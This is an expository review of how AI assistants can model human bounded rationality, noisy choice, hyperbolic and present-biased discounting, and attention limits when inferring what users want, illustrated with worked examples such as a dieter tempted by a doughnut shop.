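# Modelling human bounded rationality and time inconsistency in AI agents that assist people

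## What a model of the person is for

In research on AI assistants, a human model is the assistant's account of how a person's goals, beliefs and limits produce their actions. Assistants need one because actions are an imperfect guide to goals. People forget and overlook things, plan only a few steps ahead, and abandon their plans when a temptation is near. Psychologists and economists have described these limits for decades, and since the mid-2010s computer scientists have been building these descriptions into software that infers what people want and plans how to help them.

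Suppose Nora asks the assistant on her phone to help her eat better. At noon it plots the shortest walk to a vegetarian café. The walk passes a doughnut shop, where she cancels the directions and goes in. When the assistant plans lunch tomorrow, it will have a request and an override that conflict, and what it should do depends on why she overrode it. She may have changed her mind about food, or thought the café was shut. Or she may have wanted the café all morning, and wanted the doughnut more only for the two minutes it was in front of her. That last pattern is time inconsistency, which means reversing a preference between two future options merely because time has passed. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built the experiments in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* around a walk much like Nora's. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with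 System 1 and System 2* (2018) uses a similar standard example, a person who commits to eating healthily tomorrow and has a doughnut today.

### Working back from actions to goals

A Markov decision process is the usual way to model Nora's lunch. It has states (which corner she is standing on, whether she has eaten), actions (walk on, turn left, go in), and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after she acts. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on her present state and action, not on how she got there. A reward function assigns a number to each step, such as 10 for a meal at the café, 6 for a doughnut, and −0.1 for every block she walks. A policy is a rule that gives her action, or the probability of each action, in every state, including those she never reaches. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the rewards she can expect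 afterwards.

Given a reward function, a computer can work out the best policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function behind observed actions. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) adds a planner to this problem, which is a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. A perfectly rational person and a forgetful person have different planners. The assistant sees part of Nora's policy, assumes a planner, and solves for her reward function.

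The Bayesian version starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies it by the probability that someone with those rewards would have acted as Nora did, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The human model supplies the probability of Nora's actions. Nobody observes the reward function itself, so if the human model is wrong, the data may not show that the inferred reward is wrong too.

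There are two reasons to infer Nora's reward function rather than copy what she does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives the usual one, which is that the designer does not know in advance where the assistant will have to act, and a reward function still applies where the streets are different. The second is that a faithful copy of Nora would keep buying doughnuts.

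### Noise is a poor stand-in for bias

If the assistant assumed that Nora always takes the best action, a single slip would permanently rule out the true reward function. So most work assumes noisily rational choice, also called Boltzmann-rational choice, in which the person chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(α × value). The choice sharpness, α, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose the café is worth 1, the doughnut 0, and α is 2. Then Nora picks the café with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 88%. At α = 0 she picks each option half the time, and at α = 5 she picks the café more than 99% of the time. Under this rule, people often make small mistakes and rarely make large ones, which seems about right for a lot of behaviour.

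The rule is still the default, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls it the standard model of human decision-making. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers fit a reward function to people's choices between pairs of AI outputs, normally with one fixed α for all choices.

The rule fails when mistakes are systematic, because it treats each one as an independent random error. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and so errs in the same direction each time. An assistant might compare two accounts of her preferences. In the first, a smoke-free day is worth 1 and a day of smoking 0; in the second, the values are swapped. With α = 2, a day of smoking has probability 12% on the first account and 88% on the second, so each such day multiplies the odds in favour of the second by e²,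 about 7.4. If she has told the assistant that she wants to quit, and it starts with odds of a thousand to one for the first account, four days of smoking are enough to make the second more likely. After ten days the odds are nearly half a million to one that she prefers to smoke, and each further day of smoking makes the assistant more confident in this wrong answer.

Lowering α does not fix the rule. However low α is, the rule never gives the worse of two options a probability above one half, so no α fits a person who would rather not smoke but smokes every day. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) makes this point more generally about its simulated people with built-in biases, who are not noisily rational at any positive α. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes lowering α only for the judgements that a bias has probably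 distorted. That seems sensible for a set of ratings in which sound judgements outnumber bad ones, but for the smoker it only slows the drift towards the wrong conclusion. At α = 0.2, ten days of smoking still shift the odds by a factor of 7.4 in the wrong direction.

Steinhardt and Evans ran a version of this on a simulated procrastinator who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. Their first inference program assumed optimal choice plus an unknown amount of noise. After six days of delay, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she then finished it, the program attributed the whole sequence to heavy noise, and its estimate of what the task was worth to her returned to roughly where it had started. A second program, which also allowed for a person who overweights the near future, never assigned a high probability to her not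 caring.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) adds evidence from real people. It starts with a hypothetical commuter who has taken the slower route A four days running. If the assistant already knows that the commuter wants to get to work quickly, a model of noisily rational choice still predicts the faster route B on day five, just as it did on day one. Laidlaw and Dragan tested this model on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen together. In all three kitchen layouts, it predicted the players' next moves no better than random guessing. Their own model assumes that a person draws a whole policy, with better policies more likely, and then sticks to it, so early moves help predict later ones. Within games of under three minutes, it predicted nearly as well as a model trained on separate data from human play. The reward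 was known in this test, and Laidlaw and Dragan left inferring unknown rewards to later work. They pointed out, however, that a model that cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known is unlikely to recover the reward when it isn't.

In Chan and colleagues' simulations, treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could be worse than making no inference and keeping the prior. Assuming the right type of bias at the wrong strength was, in many cases, much better than assuming noise. All the people were simulated because of a problem throughout the field: nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so an inferred one can't be checked against it.

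Modelling a person with some bias is not always better than modelling them with none. Shah and colleagues warn in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) that picking a particular bias is a big assumption, and can lead to arbitrarily bad results if it is false. For example, an agent that attributes a graduate student's late nights to a taste for short-term reward may conclude that the student enjoys writing until three in the morning.

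### Inferring, predicting, reproducing

An assistant like Nora's can use a human model to infer what she wants from lunch, or to predict what she will do if her phone buzzes at the corner. Its developers can also use one to simulate her, so that they can test the assistant before she gets it. A model may be good for one of these uses and bad for another.

Inferring a person's values is the most demanding use of the model. The model has to be right about how values turn into actions, including the direction of the person's errors, and accurate prediction does not guarantee that. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on boring work for the sake of something important on day 100. A system that thinks she enjoys boring work predicts her correctly on 99 days out of 100 but is wrong about what she values. This matters most when people most want help. Benthall and Shekman (2023)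 observe in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* that a person may want such a service precisely when they are unable to act in their own best interest. Their behaviour is then the least reliable evidence of their values.

Hong and colleagues prove one discouraging theorem and one encouraging theorem about whether the model has to be perfect. The discouraging theorem says that, in problems with continuous actions, for any set of observations there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model but whose true reward function is far from the inferred one. But this person is contrived, with oddities at exactly the actions the assistant happened to observe.

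The encouraging theorem assumes a smoothness condition, roughly that raising the reward for chocolate never makes anyone switch to vanilla. If the condition holds, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the gap between real and assumed behaviour. The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, averaged over the situations the person actually gets into. Experiments with simulated biases and with recorded human demonstrations fitted this optimistic picture, so a better human model should lead to better inferences. For the smoker, however, the gap is large, so the theorem still allows a large error in the inferred reward.

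To predict how a person will respond to help, the model has to cover situations that the assistant itself creates. Nora got no reminders at her past lunches, so those lunches are weak evidence of what a reminder would do. To predict its effect, the assistant needs some idea of what she believes, notices and remembers. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) give an example in *More Than Irrational*, where simulated users must look at an object, remember it, and walk to the matching end of a maze. The assistant can stay silent, remind the user of what they saw, which carries a small penalty, or tell them where to go, which carries a larger one. It learned to leave users with good memories mostly alone, to give moderately forgetful users more reminders, and to give direct instructions to those who would forget a reminder at once. A model that predicted only wrong turns could not have usefully distinguished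 the last two groups.

The user's reply to an offer of help also provides new evidence about them. The assistant in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) treats each proposal as an intervention and uses the cognitively limited user's answer to update its beliefs about them. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) points out that the user models in earlier assistants of this kind help the system decide what to do for the person, but leave out what the person could work out from a message without further explanation.

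A model meant to reproduce a person's behaviour must make the same kinds of mistakes as the person, equally often, but it doesn't need a reward function. Laidlaw and Dragan trained such a copy by imitation on human games and used it as the partner for testing their Overcooked robots. An earlier team had found that scores with a similar copy tracked scores with real people well. Robots that had trained with a noisily rational partner tended to do badly with the copy. Copies need a lot of data from the setting where they will be used, and they may not carry over to another. A perfect copy of Nora would also buy the doughnut every time, which is the right behaviour for testing an assistant but doesn't show what she would want the assistant to do about it.

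### Two ideas of limited rationality

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Herbert Simon introduced the term *bounded rationality* in 1957 for his proposal to replace the perfectly rational "economic man" with a chooser who has only the information and computing power that real organisms have. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) listed what the classical picture requires: knowledge of all the alternatives, the ability to compute the consequences of each, certainty about how one will value those consequences now and in the future, and a single scale on which to compare them. Nora lacks at least the certainty about how she will value the consequences.

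Simon's replacement had two parts, search and satisficing. People look through options one at a time and stop at the first that meets their aspiration level, a standard that rises when good options are plentiful and falls when they are scarce. On this account, Nora may have chosen the doughnut shop only because she reached it first and it was good enough. Temptation need not explain her choice, and the assistant might do better to route her past another decent lunch place first than to warn her about sugar.

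Computational rationality is the later idea that people do as well as they can given their limits and beliefs. Zhu and colleagues give the example of someone looking for a lost phone in places that seem absurd to an onlooker but are the best places to look given what the person remembers. In their formal model, faulty memory corrupts the person's record of past observations. The person forms beliefs from that record by the ordinary rules of probability, then acts optimally on those beliefs, apart from a little noise.

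The two ideas sound alike but differ on maximisation. The economist George Stigler had treated search as a cost to weigh against its benefits. Simon complained that this poured the theory "back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization". He had shown the same formal equivalence himself a few years earlier, but he objected that a person who can't solve the original problem is unlikely to be able to solve the harder one of how long to spend on it. Defenders of maximisation can reply that people need only behave *as if* they had solved it.

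The maximising view has a practical advantage for someone building an assistant. If the person's memory or the screen layout changes, the builder can recompute the best behaviour and get a new prediction, whereas with a satisficing model somebody has to set the search order and aspiration level again. But a modeller who can add limits at will can make almost any behaviour come out optimal, so the limits need evidence beyond the behaviour they are meant to explain.

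Noisily rational choice, as it stands, belongs to neither camp. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that to follow the rule exactly a person would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly, which Simon denied people can do. However, a close relative of the rule does follow from a limit, and *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* uses a user model of this family. Suppose the person starts from a habit, and departing from it takes mental effort equal to 1/α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what they do and what habit would have them do. The best they can do is then to choose each option with probability proportional to its habitual probability times exp(α × value). If Nora's habit is to choose the doughnut nine days in ten, and the café is still worth 1, the doughnut 0 and α is still 2, she reaches the café only 45% of the time. She now takes the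 worse option more often than not, which the plain noisy rule could never produce.

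## Choosing a model of how people discount the future

Noise and habit can explain why Nora ends up with the worse lunch, but not why she would want the café at noon, the doughnut when she reaches the shop, and the café again an hour later. To explain that, the assistant needs a model in which the weight she gives a reward depends on how long she must wait for it. A discount function, d(t), gives this weight, so a reward t time steps away counts for d(t) times what it would count for now. She values a plan by multiplying each reward by its weight and adding the results. Anything she would rather avoid counts as a negative reward and is weighted the same way.

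### Three discount functions

Most of the literature uses one of these:

- Exponential discounting: d(t) = δᵗ, with δ between 0 and 1. Each extra step of waiting shrinks a reward by the same proportion.
- Hyperbolic discounting: d(t) = 1/(1 + kt). A larger k means more impatience, and each extra step shrinks the reward by a smaller proportion than the step before.
- Quasi-hyperbolic, or β–δ, discounting: a reward now has weight 1, and a reward t steps away has weight βδᵗ. A β below 1 is present bias, meaning extra weight on what happens now over everything later. With β = 1 the function is exponential.

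Take someone who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per day, so that d(t) = 1/(1 + t), and offer her $100 today or $110 tomorrow. She compares 100 with 110/2 = 55 and takes the $100. Now push both payments back by 30 days. She compares 100/31 = 3.23 with 110/32 = 3.44 and chooses the $110. If she is free to revise that choice, she will. Nine days before the first payment the two offers are level, at 10 each, and from then on she wants the $100. (A k of 1 per day is absurdly steep for money, since it makes $100 in a month worth about $3. But any k above 0.1 per day produces the same reversal.)

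An exponential discounter never does this. She compares 100 with 110δ, whatever the date, so she always waits if δ is above about 0.91 and never waits if it is below. An encyclopedia entry by Cheung (2024) draws both cases, and neither person changes her mind as time passes, so someone can be impatient without being inconsistent.

With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the β–δ discounter also reverses her preference. She values the $100 at 100 and the later payment at 55 if the $100 is available today, but at 50 and 55 if both payments are 30 days further off. She switches only when the $100 becomes immediate, whereas the hyperbolic discounter switches more than a week earlier. An assistant meant to intervene before the switch would therefore have to act earlier under the hyperbolic model.

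The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only kind that rules out preference reversals over time. Skalse and Abate (2025) restate this result in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. They call a discount function d(t) temporally consistent if, whenever one sequence of rewards is preferred to another, it is still preferred after both are delayed by the same number of steps. This holds if and only if d(t) is proportional to δᵗ for some constant δ.

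The choice between a reward at time t and a larger one at t + 1 depends on the ratio d(t + 1)/d(t). For the hyperbola 1/(1 + t), this ratio is 1/2 at t = 0 and 2/3 at t = 1. A later reward 1.75 times as large as the earlier one is therefore worth 0.875 times as much at t = 0 but about 1.17 times as much at t = 1, so the preference reverses. Whenever the ratio varies with t, some pair of rewards will produce such a reversal. Preventing every reversal requires a constant ratio, which gives δᵗ.

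The theorem assumes that a person always measures delays from the present. If she instead measured them from the day she made her first plan, she could use any discount function without reversing her preferences.

### The gym membership

Skalse and Abate give the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. She can go home, which is worth 0, or buy a membership, which is worth −1. Once she has bought it, she can go home, again worth 0, or exercise, which is worth −16 and brings a benefit of +30 one step later. She weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t), so the current step counts in full, the next counts for a half, and the one after for a third.

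Before she buys, the plan to buy and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1. Going home is worth 0, and buying the membership and then going home is worth −1, so she prefers to buy and exercise. Once she has bought the membership, exercising and its benefit are both one step closer. The −16 for exercising now counts in full and the benefit is halved, so exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is better.

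What she does next depends on how she plans:

- A naive agent makes the best plan from where she stands, takes its first step, and then plans again without expecting to. She buys the membership and goes home. Judged from the start, this is the worst of the three outcomes.
- A sophisticated agent reasons backwards from the last decision. She sees that she would skip the exercise, so the real choice is between −1 for an unused membership and 0 for going home. She goes home.
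- A resolute agent keeps the weights she had at the start. She buys, exercises, and gets the +1.

Skalse and Abate prove that under exponential discounting all three agents follow the same ordinary optimal policy. They do not settle which agent is most like a real person, and even if we knew, a person's behaviour at the gym would not reveal their whole reward function.

The three agents act the same way under β–δ discounting as under the hyperbola. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, buying and exercising is worth −1 + 0.5 × (−16 + 30) = +6 at the start, and exercising is worth −16 + 0.5 × 30 = −1 after the purchase. But commitment devices, which are arrangements made in advance that remove or penalise a later tempting choice, have different values under the two discount functions. If the gym sold a membership that forced her to exercise, the sophisticated agent would pay up to 1 extra for it under the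 hyperbola, but up to 6 extra under β–δ. An assistant that had fitted both models to the same visits could give quite different advice about whether to sign, depending on which model it used.

People who foresee their own present bias can end up worse off than people who don't. In *Sophisticated present bias*, Collins gives the example of a person with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 who can watch an OK film today (worth 6), a good one next week (10) or a great one in two weeks (16). A naive person plans to wait for the great film, which is worth 8 to him now, but next week he gives in and watches the good one. A sophisticated person knows he would give in, so he rules out the great film. The good film is worth only 5 to him today, so he watches the OK one. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) found more generally, in *Doing It Now or Later*, that a small present bias can severely harm only sophisticated people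 when the reward is immediate, and only naive people, who procrastinate, when the cost is immediate.

### How strong present bias is

With δ = 1, the person at the gym changes her mind only if β is below 16/30, or about 0.53. Most estimates of β are much closer to 1.

Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) pooled 86 studies in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. They estimate β for money at 0.938 (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) after correcting for selective reporting, in which researchers publish the results that fit expectations. For non-monetary rewards they estimate 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857). Present bias for effort was stronger than for money but weaker than for other rewards, such as things people consume. At β = 0.75, exercising after buying the membership is worth −16 + 22.5 = +6.5, so the average participant would have gone to the gym, and the person in the example has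 a much stronger present bias.

An earlier meta-analysis covered only experiments that used the convex time budget. In this method, participants divide a sum of money or an amount of work between two dates, and whatever they shift to the later date grows at a stated interest rate. By varying the dates and the rate, the experimenter can estimate β, δ and the curvature of the person's utility together. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. The average β was close to 1 for money and between 0.88 and 0.91 for effort. They also found modest selective reporting, and used two correction methods to reach a corrected β of 0.90 to 0.93 for effort. A third method, a simple regression on the standard errors, gives 0.993, which is statistically indistinguishable from no present bias. There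 are only 24 estimates for effort, so it is hard to say which correction to trust.

A likely reason for the gap between money and everything else is that people can save and borrow. Someone paid today can spend the money later, so the payment date is a poor guide to when they will enjoy it. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, tested this by studying choices about both effort and money over time. They found very little time inconsistency for money and considerably more for effort. But present bias can also appear with money. In an experiment with Chinese high-school students, Cheung, Tymula and Wang found that participants took 7% more money at the sooner date when they decided on that day than when they decided in advance. For food the difference was 4.2%. The researchers suggest that participants in other studies may have been too well off to have much trouble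 with self-control.

The experiments on unpleasant work most closely resemble what an assistant has to predict, because they follow the same people over time. In Augenblick and Rabin's *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, 100 people spent seven weeks choosing, at various wages, how many tedious transcription tasks to do immediately and how many on later dates. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which gives a β of 0.83.

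These figures may understate present bias. Experimenters commonly carry out only one of a participant's many choices, picked at random, so each choice probably won't count. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days ahead and once when work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to count. This single recent experiment needs repeating, but if the result holds, something both immediate and certain, such as a doughnut in a shop window, is more tempting than the pooled averages suggest.

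### Whether people see it coming

Agents can range from fully naive to fully sophisticated. Economists usually describe this range with a second number, the β that a person expects to have in future. This expected β is 1 for a fully naive person and equals the true β for a fully sophisticated one.

Estimates of how well people foresee their own present bias vary more than estimates of β do. Augenblick and Rabin asked participants to predict their later choices, and estimated that people understood only 9–18% of their present bias. Someone whose β is 0.83 would expect it to be 0.97 or 0.98 next time, so they would be nearly naive. In an online experiment by Cerrone and colleagues (2026), participants chose 14% fewer tasks when the work was for the same day, and had predicted 10% fewer, so they foresaw most of the drop. Cerrone and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to an assumption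 in earlier studies, including Augenblick and Rabin's, that people are equally sophisticated about money and effort. This assumption can bias the estimates.

Fedyk found that people doing a tedious task showed almost no awareness of their own present bias but expected it in the other participants. If this holds outside the laboratory, Nora's sincere forecast that she will walk past the doughnut shop is poor evidence about what she will do. The assistant might learn more by asking her what most people on her diet would do.

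### Preference or mistake

People can appear to discount hyperbolically without having hyperbolic preferences, because they miscalculate what delayed rewards are worth to them. To work out what $50 in a year is worth now, a person has to combine an amount, a delay and a discount rate, which is hard to do in one's head. People who do it badly may react too little to the length of the delay. They will then undervalue rewards that are slightly delayed and overvalue those that are very delayed, which looks just like hyperbolic discounting.

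Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this by removing the delay. In the ordinary version, participants said what amount today would be as good to them as, say, $50 in 12 months. In the "atemporal mirror", they valued $50 shrunk 12 times, by 4% each time, with any payment made immediately. The mirror has a correct answer, $50 × 0.96¹² or about $30.64, and any other answer could only reduce a participant's earnings. Yet the 500 participants undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued those that had shrunk many times. Their implied impatience fell by 4.8 percentage points for each extra year's worth of shrinking, compared with 5.6 points for each extra year of delay. Fitting the β–δ model to the mirror answers gave the correct δ of 0.96 but a β of 0.85, even though the mirror involved no delay. People who made larger errors in the mirror also tended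 to appear more hyperbolic when valuing delayed payments; the correlation between their answers in the two versions was 0.34.

Enke and colleagues backed this up in two ways. They asked 645 people how certain they were of their valuations, and repeated some of the questions. In decisions that were both certain and consistent, impatience declined with delay only about a tenth as steeply as in the rest. They also gave 302 people amounts or dates written as arithmetic problems, such as one year written as (6 × 2/3 − 3) years plus some months and days that came to zero. Choices became more hyperbolic, but these participants also had only 25 seconds per screen, so the time limit may explain part of the effect.

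Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, reach a similar conclusion from theory. They model a person who does not discount the future but has to imagine how good each future event will be, with errors of variance nt, where t is the delay. If events of this kind are worth 0 on average, with variance v, then by Bayes' rule her best estimate is the value she imagined multiplied by v/(v + nt). This factor equals 1/(1 + kt), with k = n/v, so a perfectly patient person who forecasts by Bayes' rule acts like a hyperbolic discounter.

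Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a driver who sees a pothole ahead. Swerving costs 2 and hitting this pothole will cost 4, but the average pothole costs only 1. At this distance, the variance of the error in what she sees is nine times the variance among potholes, so on average her estimate moves only a tenth of the way from 1 to 4. She expects a cost of 1.3, which is less than the cost of swerving, so she drives on. She does this because her estimate is noisy, not because she cares less about damage that is two seconds away. Gabaix and Laibson also point to monkeys that seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but hardly at all in a foraging task with the same timing.

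The two explanations aren't fully consistent. The mirrors have no future events to forecast, so forecasting errors can't explain people's choices in them. Enke and colleagues think people have trouble combining the parts of the problem.

Uncertain risk can produce the same curve. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) considers a reward that may disappear while a person waits, at a constant rate that she doesn't know. If her beliefs about the rate follow a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, the reward has a probability of 1/(1 + t/b)ᵃ of still being there after time t. This is the ordinary hyperbola when a = 1. As she waits and the reward survives, she lowers her estimate of the rate. In the paper's equations, this divides the weights on all the remaining rewards by the same number, so her ranking of plans doesn't change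 and she is in effect a resolute agent. Uncertain risk could therefore explain why, on the same day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but not why she would switch to the $100 after waiting the 30 days.

### How much present bias survives

The best evidence against a pure complexity account comes from Enke and colleagues' own experiments. In some questions, they delayed both payments by the same amount, four to six months. This left the interval between the payments unchanged, so insensitivity to its length should affect both versions equally. Yet participants were more impatient when the earlier payment was immediate, by 3 to 4 percentage points a year. Neither uncertainty about their answers nor the disguised sums strengthened this effect, and it reversed in the mirrors. Enke and colleagues conclude that the extra impatience is true present bias,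 but that it is much smaller than the shape of the discount curve would suggest.

Demand for commitment also helps distinguish present bias from forecasting errors. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, a person reverses her preferences but never wants to restrict her own options, because she expects her later self to know more. They think this may be why so few products sell commitment for its own sake. However, in the published version of the effort study, *Working over Time*, people who showed more present bias in allocating work were also more likely to want a binding commitment. We would expect this from people who know they have a self-control problem, and it is hard to explain as a forecasting error. Gabaix and Laibson say that forecasting errors coexist with present bias.

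Most of the curvature in hypothetical choices about money is therefore probably error. A smaller present bias also seems to be real and to matter more for work and food, but this is less certain because Enke and colleagues studied only money and delivery-food vouchers. They suspect that decisions about consumption are complex in the same way.

### Why the cause matters to an assistant

Suppose Nora chooses a small bonus now over a larger pension contribution. If she finds the pension hard to value, the assistant should calculate what each option would pay and show her. Enke and colleagues regard such choices as errors to reduce rather than preferences to accommodate. An assistant that fitted a hyperbolic curve to her choices and planned on her behalf would repeat her arithmetic mistakes more consistently than she makes them. Gabaix and Laibson cite a programme that explained to older workers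 how delaying retirement would raise their Social Security payments. A year later, the workers' labour supply was four percentage points higher. In a related study, Enke and Graeber found that people who were unsure of their own valuations were much more likely to follow expert advice, so the people who most need the calculations may also be the most willing to use them.

If Nora has a present bias, she may understand the sums perfectly and still take the bonus, so the timing of the choice matters more. The assistant could ask her a month before the bonus is due, or offer her a way to commit in advance. If she instead makes forecasting errors, committing early would leave her worse off on average, because she will have better information later. She needs a better forecast of the pension when she chooses.

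To get some evidence about which case it is dealing with, the assistant can lay out the calculation and see whether her choice changes, or move both options into the future and see whether she reverses her choice. Asking for a commitment points to present bias, but declining one shows little, because naive present-biased people don't want commitments either.

### Which model for which job

Exponential discounting has one parameter and is the easiest model to compute with. The value of a state depends only on the state, solving one recursive equation gives the best policy, and with δ below 1 and bounded rewards, the total discounted reward stays finite even if the problem never ends. Exponential discounting is a reasonable first model for financial choices, where measured β is near 1, if the assistant models mistakes in valuation separately. It cannot represent Nora changing her mind just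 because the doughnut is close.

The hyperbola also has one parameter. Skalse and Abate prefer it because it fits the results of many behavioural experiments. It predicts one-off choices well over a wide range of delays, whether those choices reflect preferences or errors. If they reflect errors, however, the curve will stop fitting once the assistant presents the options more clearly.

Hyperbolic discounting is awkward for long sequences of decisions. The computer has to keep a value for each state at each delay. The weights 1/(1 + kt) also add up to infinity, so in an endless problem with steady rewards, every plan can have infinite value. Skalse and Abate therefore assume that every episode ends. Schultheis and colleagues use the two-parameter version, which keeps values finite when rewards are bounded and the exponent a is above 1, and they train a neural network to approximate those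 values. They also recovered discount functions from decisions, but only in two simulated problems.

The β–δ model has two parameters and is easier to plan with than the hyperbola. For a naive person, the computer solves the ordinary exponential problem once to get the value of each next state. In the model, she then picks the action with the highest immediate reward plus βδ times that value. For a sophisticated person, the computer works backwards from the end, and the value of each next state is based on what she will actually do from there. The modeller also has to decide how long "now" lasts. Imai and colleagues mention an experiment in which delaying payment by a few hours substantially reduced present bias, so a model with one-day steps might miss the effect at Nora's corner.

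Modellers also choose between naive, sophisticated and resolute agents, and partial foresight adds a third parameter. Skalse and Abate show that one problem can have several sophisticated policies with different values, and that a mixture of two of them need not be sophisticated. They get a unique answer by assuming that the person chooses at random between equally good actions. Resolute agents may need to track the time since they made their plan, because the right action in a state can depend on when they reach it.

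For Nora's lunch, a mostly naive β–δ model with time steps of a few minutes is a sensible start. The temptation is immediate, the reward is food, and the experiments on foresight give little reason to expect her to fully foresee her self-control problem. An assistant has to fit β to her own choices, since a pooled average of 0.75 may be far from her value. Some researchers replace the discount function with two selves, one impulsive and one that plans.

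## Choosing a model of attention, memory, planning and reaction time

Nora could fail to reach the café for reasons other than present bias. She might take her usual turning without thinking, fail to work out that a shorter street also leads there, forget which street it is on, or notice the assistant's message only after she has passed the corner. A noisily rational model treats all of these as the same kind of mistake. Modelling the specific cognitive limit makes it possible to predict which mistakes she will make and when, and the right help depends on which limit is causing them.

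### Attention and effort

The earlier formula for choice under habit comes from a short optimisation. Let q(a) be the probability that Nora would choose option a without thinking, U(a) its value to her, and p(a) the probability that she chooses it after some thought. She picks p to maximise

Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/α) Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)).

The first sum is her expected value, and the second term is the effort of departing from her default. At the best p, she can't gain by shifting a little probability from one option to another, so U(a) − (1/α) log(p(a)/q(a)) must be the same for every option. Rearranging gives p(a) proportional to q(a)exp(αU(a)).

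If an option has a default probability of 0.1 and is worth 1 more than the only alternative, its default odds are 1 to 9, and thinking multiplies them by e to the power α. A person therefore chooses it 23% of the time at α = 1 and 86% at α = 4. At α = 4, going from 86% to certainty would gain her 0.14 in value but require extra effort equivalent to about 0.18, so she stops at 86%.

Under plain noise with α = 1, she would choose the better option 73% of the time. An assistant that assumed plain noise and saw her choose it 23% of the time would conclude that it was worth 1.2 less to her than the alternative, when it is actually worth 1 more.

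To avoid this mistake, the assistant has to measure the default separately from the values. It can infer q from choices with nothing at stake, and α from how her choices change when the stakes change by a known amount. It can't separate habit from preference using a record of the same choice at the same stakes, however long the record is.

Experimenters can sometimes set the default themselves. *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts* (Lancia, Eluchans and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed an experiment in which people followed arrows along the same route round a virtual maze five times, then had to find their way between pairs of landmarks 40 times. The paper took the trained route as the default and measured, in bits, how far each person's path departed from it. People told only to reach the goal departed further when a shortcut would save more steps, as the formula predicts.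 People told to take a shortcut departed further on average, but the size of the saving made no clear difference.

Most participants' effort varied a lot from trial to trial, so one fixed α per person is probably too simple. The measure also depends heavily on how the researcher defines the default. Walking the trained route backwards counts as very effortful here because it reverses the default action at every corner, though it may have been the easiest option for the walker.

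The economist Christopher Sims introduced a closely related theory called rational inattention. The person doesn't know which option is better today. She can find out, but this takes effort in proportion to the information she takes in. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that her choices then follow the same formula, but q is now how often she chooses each option on average across all situations, rather than a habit. She sets q as well as she can.

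The two versions can give very different predictions. Suppose a second café is better than Nora's usual one by 1 on one day in ten and worse by 1 on the rest, and α is 1. Under rational inattention, checking isn't worth the effort, so she never goes there. If the second café becomes the better one on four days in ten, and she knows this, she goes there on 52% of its good days. If she instead had a habit with q fixed at 0.1, she would go there on 23% of its good days in both cases. So if she is rationally inattentive, the assistant could change her behaviour just by telling her that the café has improved, whereas changing a habit would take practice. To fit the rational version, the assistant also needs to know how often she believes each option is best.

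*Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* uses the formula to model whether a person accepts a proposal. The default leans more strongly towards rejection when the proposed change is larger.

People also overlook some things entirely. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse et al., 2025) models a driver who plans using a simplified mental picture of the road that contains only some of the objects on it. A picture scores higher if the resulting plan works well on the real road, and loses a point for each object it contains. Biases towards noticing or ignoring certain kinds of object adjust the score. The driver picks a picture at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely, and then drives as if the objects missing from it did not exist.

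In a small grid world, a simulated driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice drove over patches that a fully attentive driver would have avoided. Banerjee and colleagues then tried to reproduce its routes with a standard model that assumes full attention. They fitted the amount of noise, the discount rate and a reward for driving on ice, but these did not reproduce the effects of failing to notice the ice. The best-fitting model was too erratic and sometimes never reached the goal. It also kept mostly to one of two ice patches that the original driver had used about equally.

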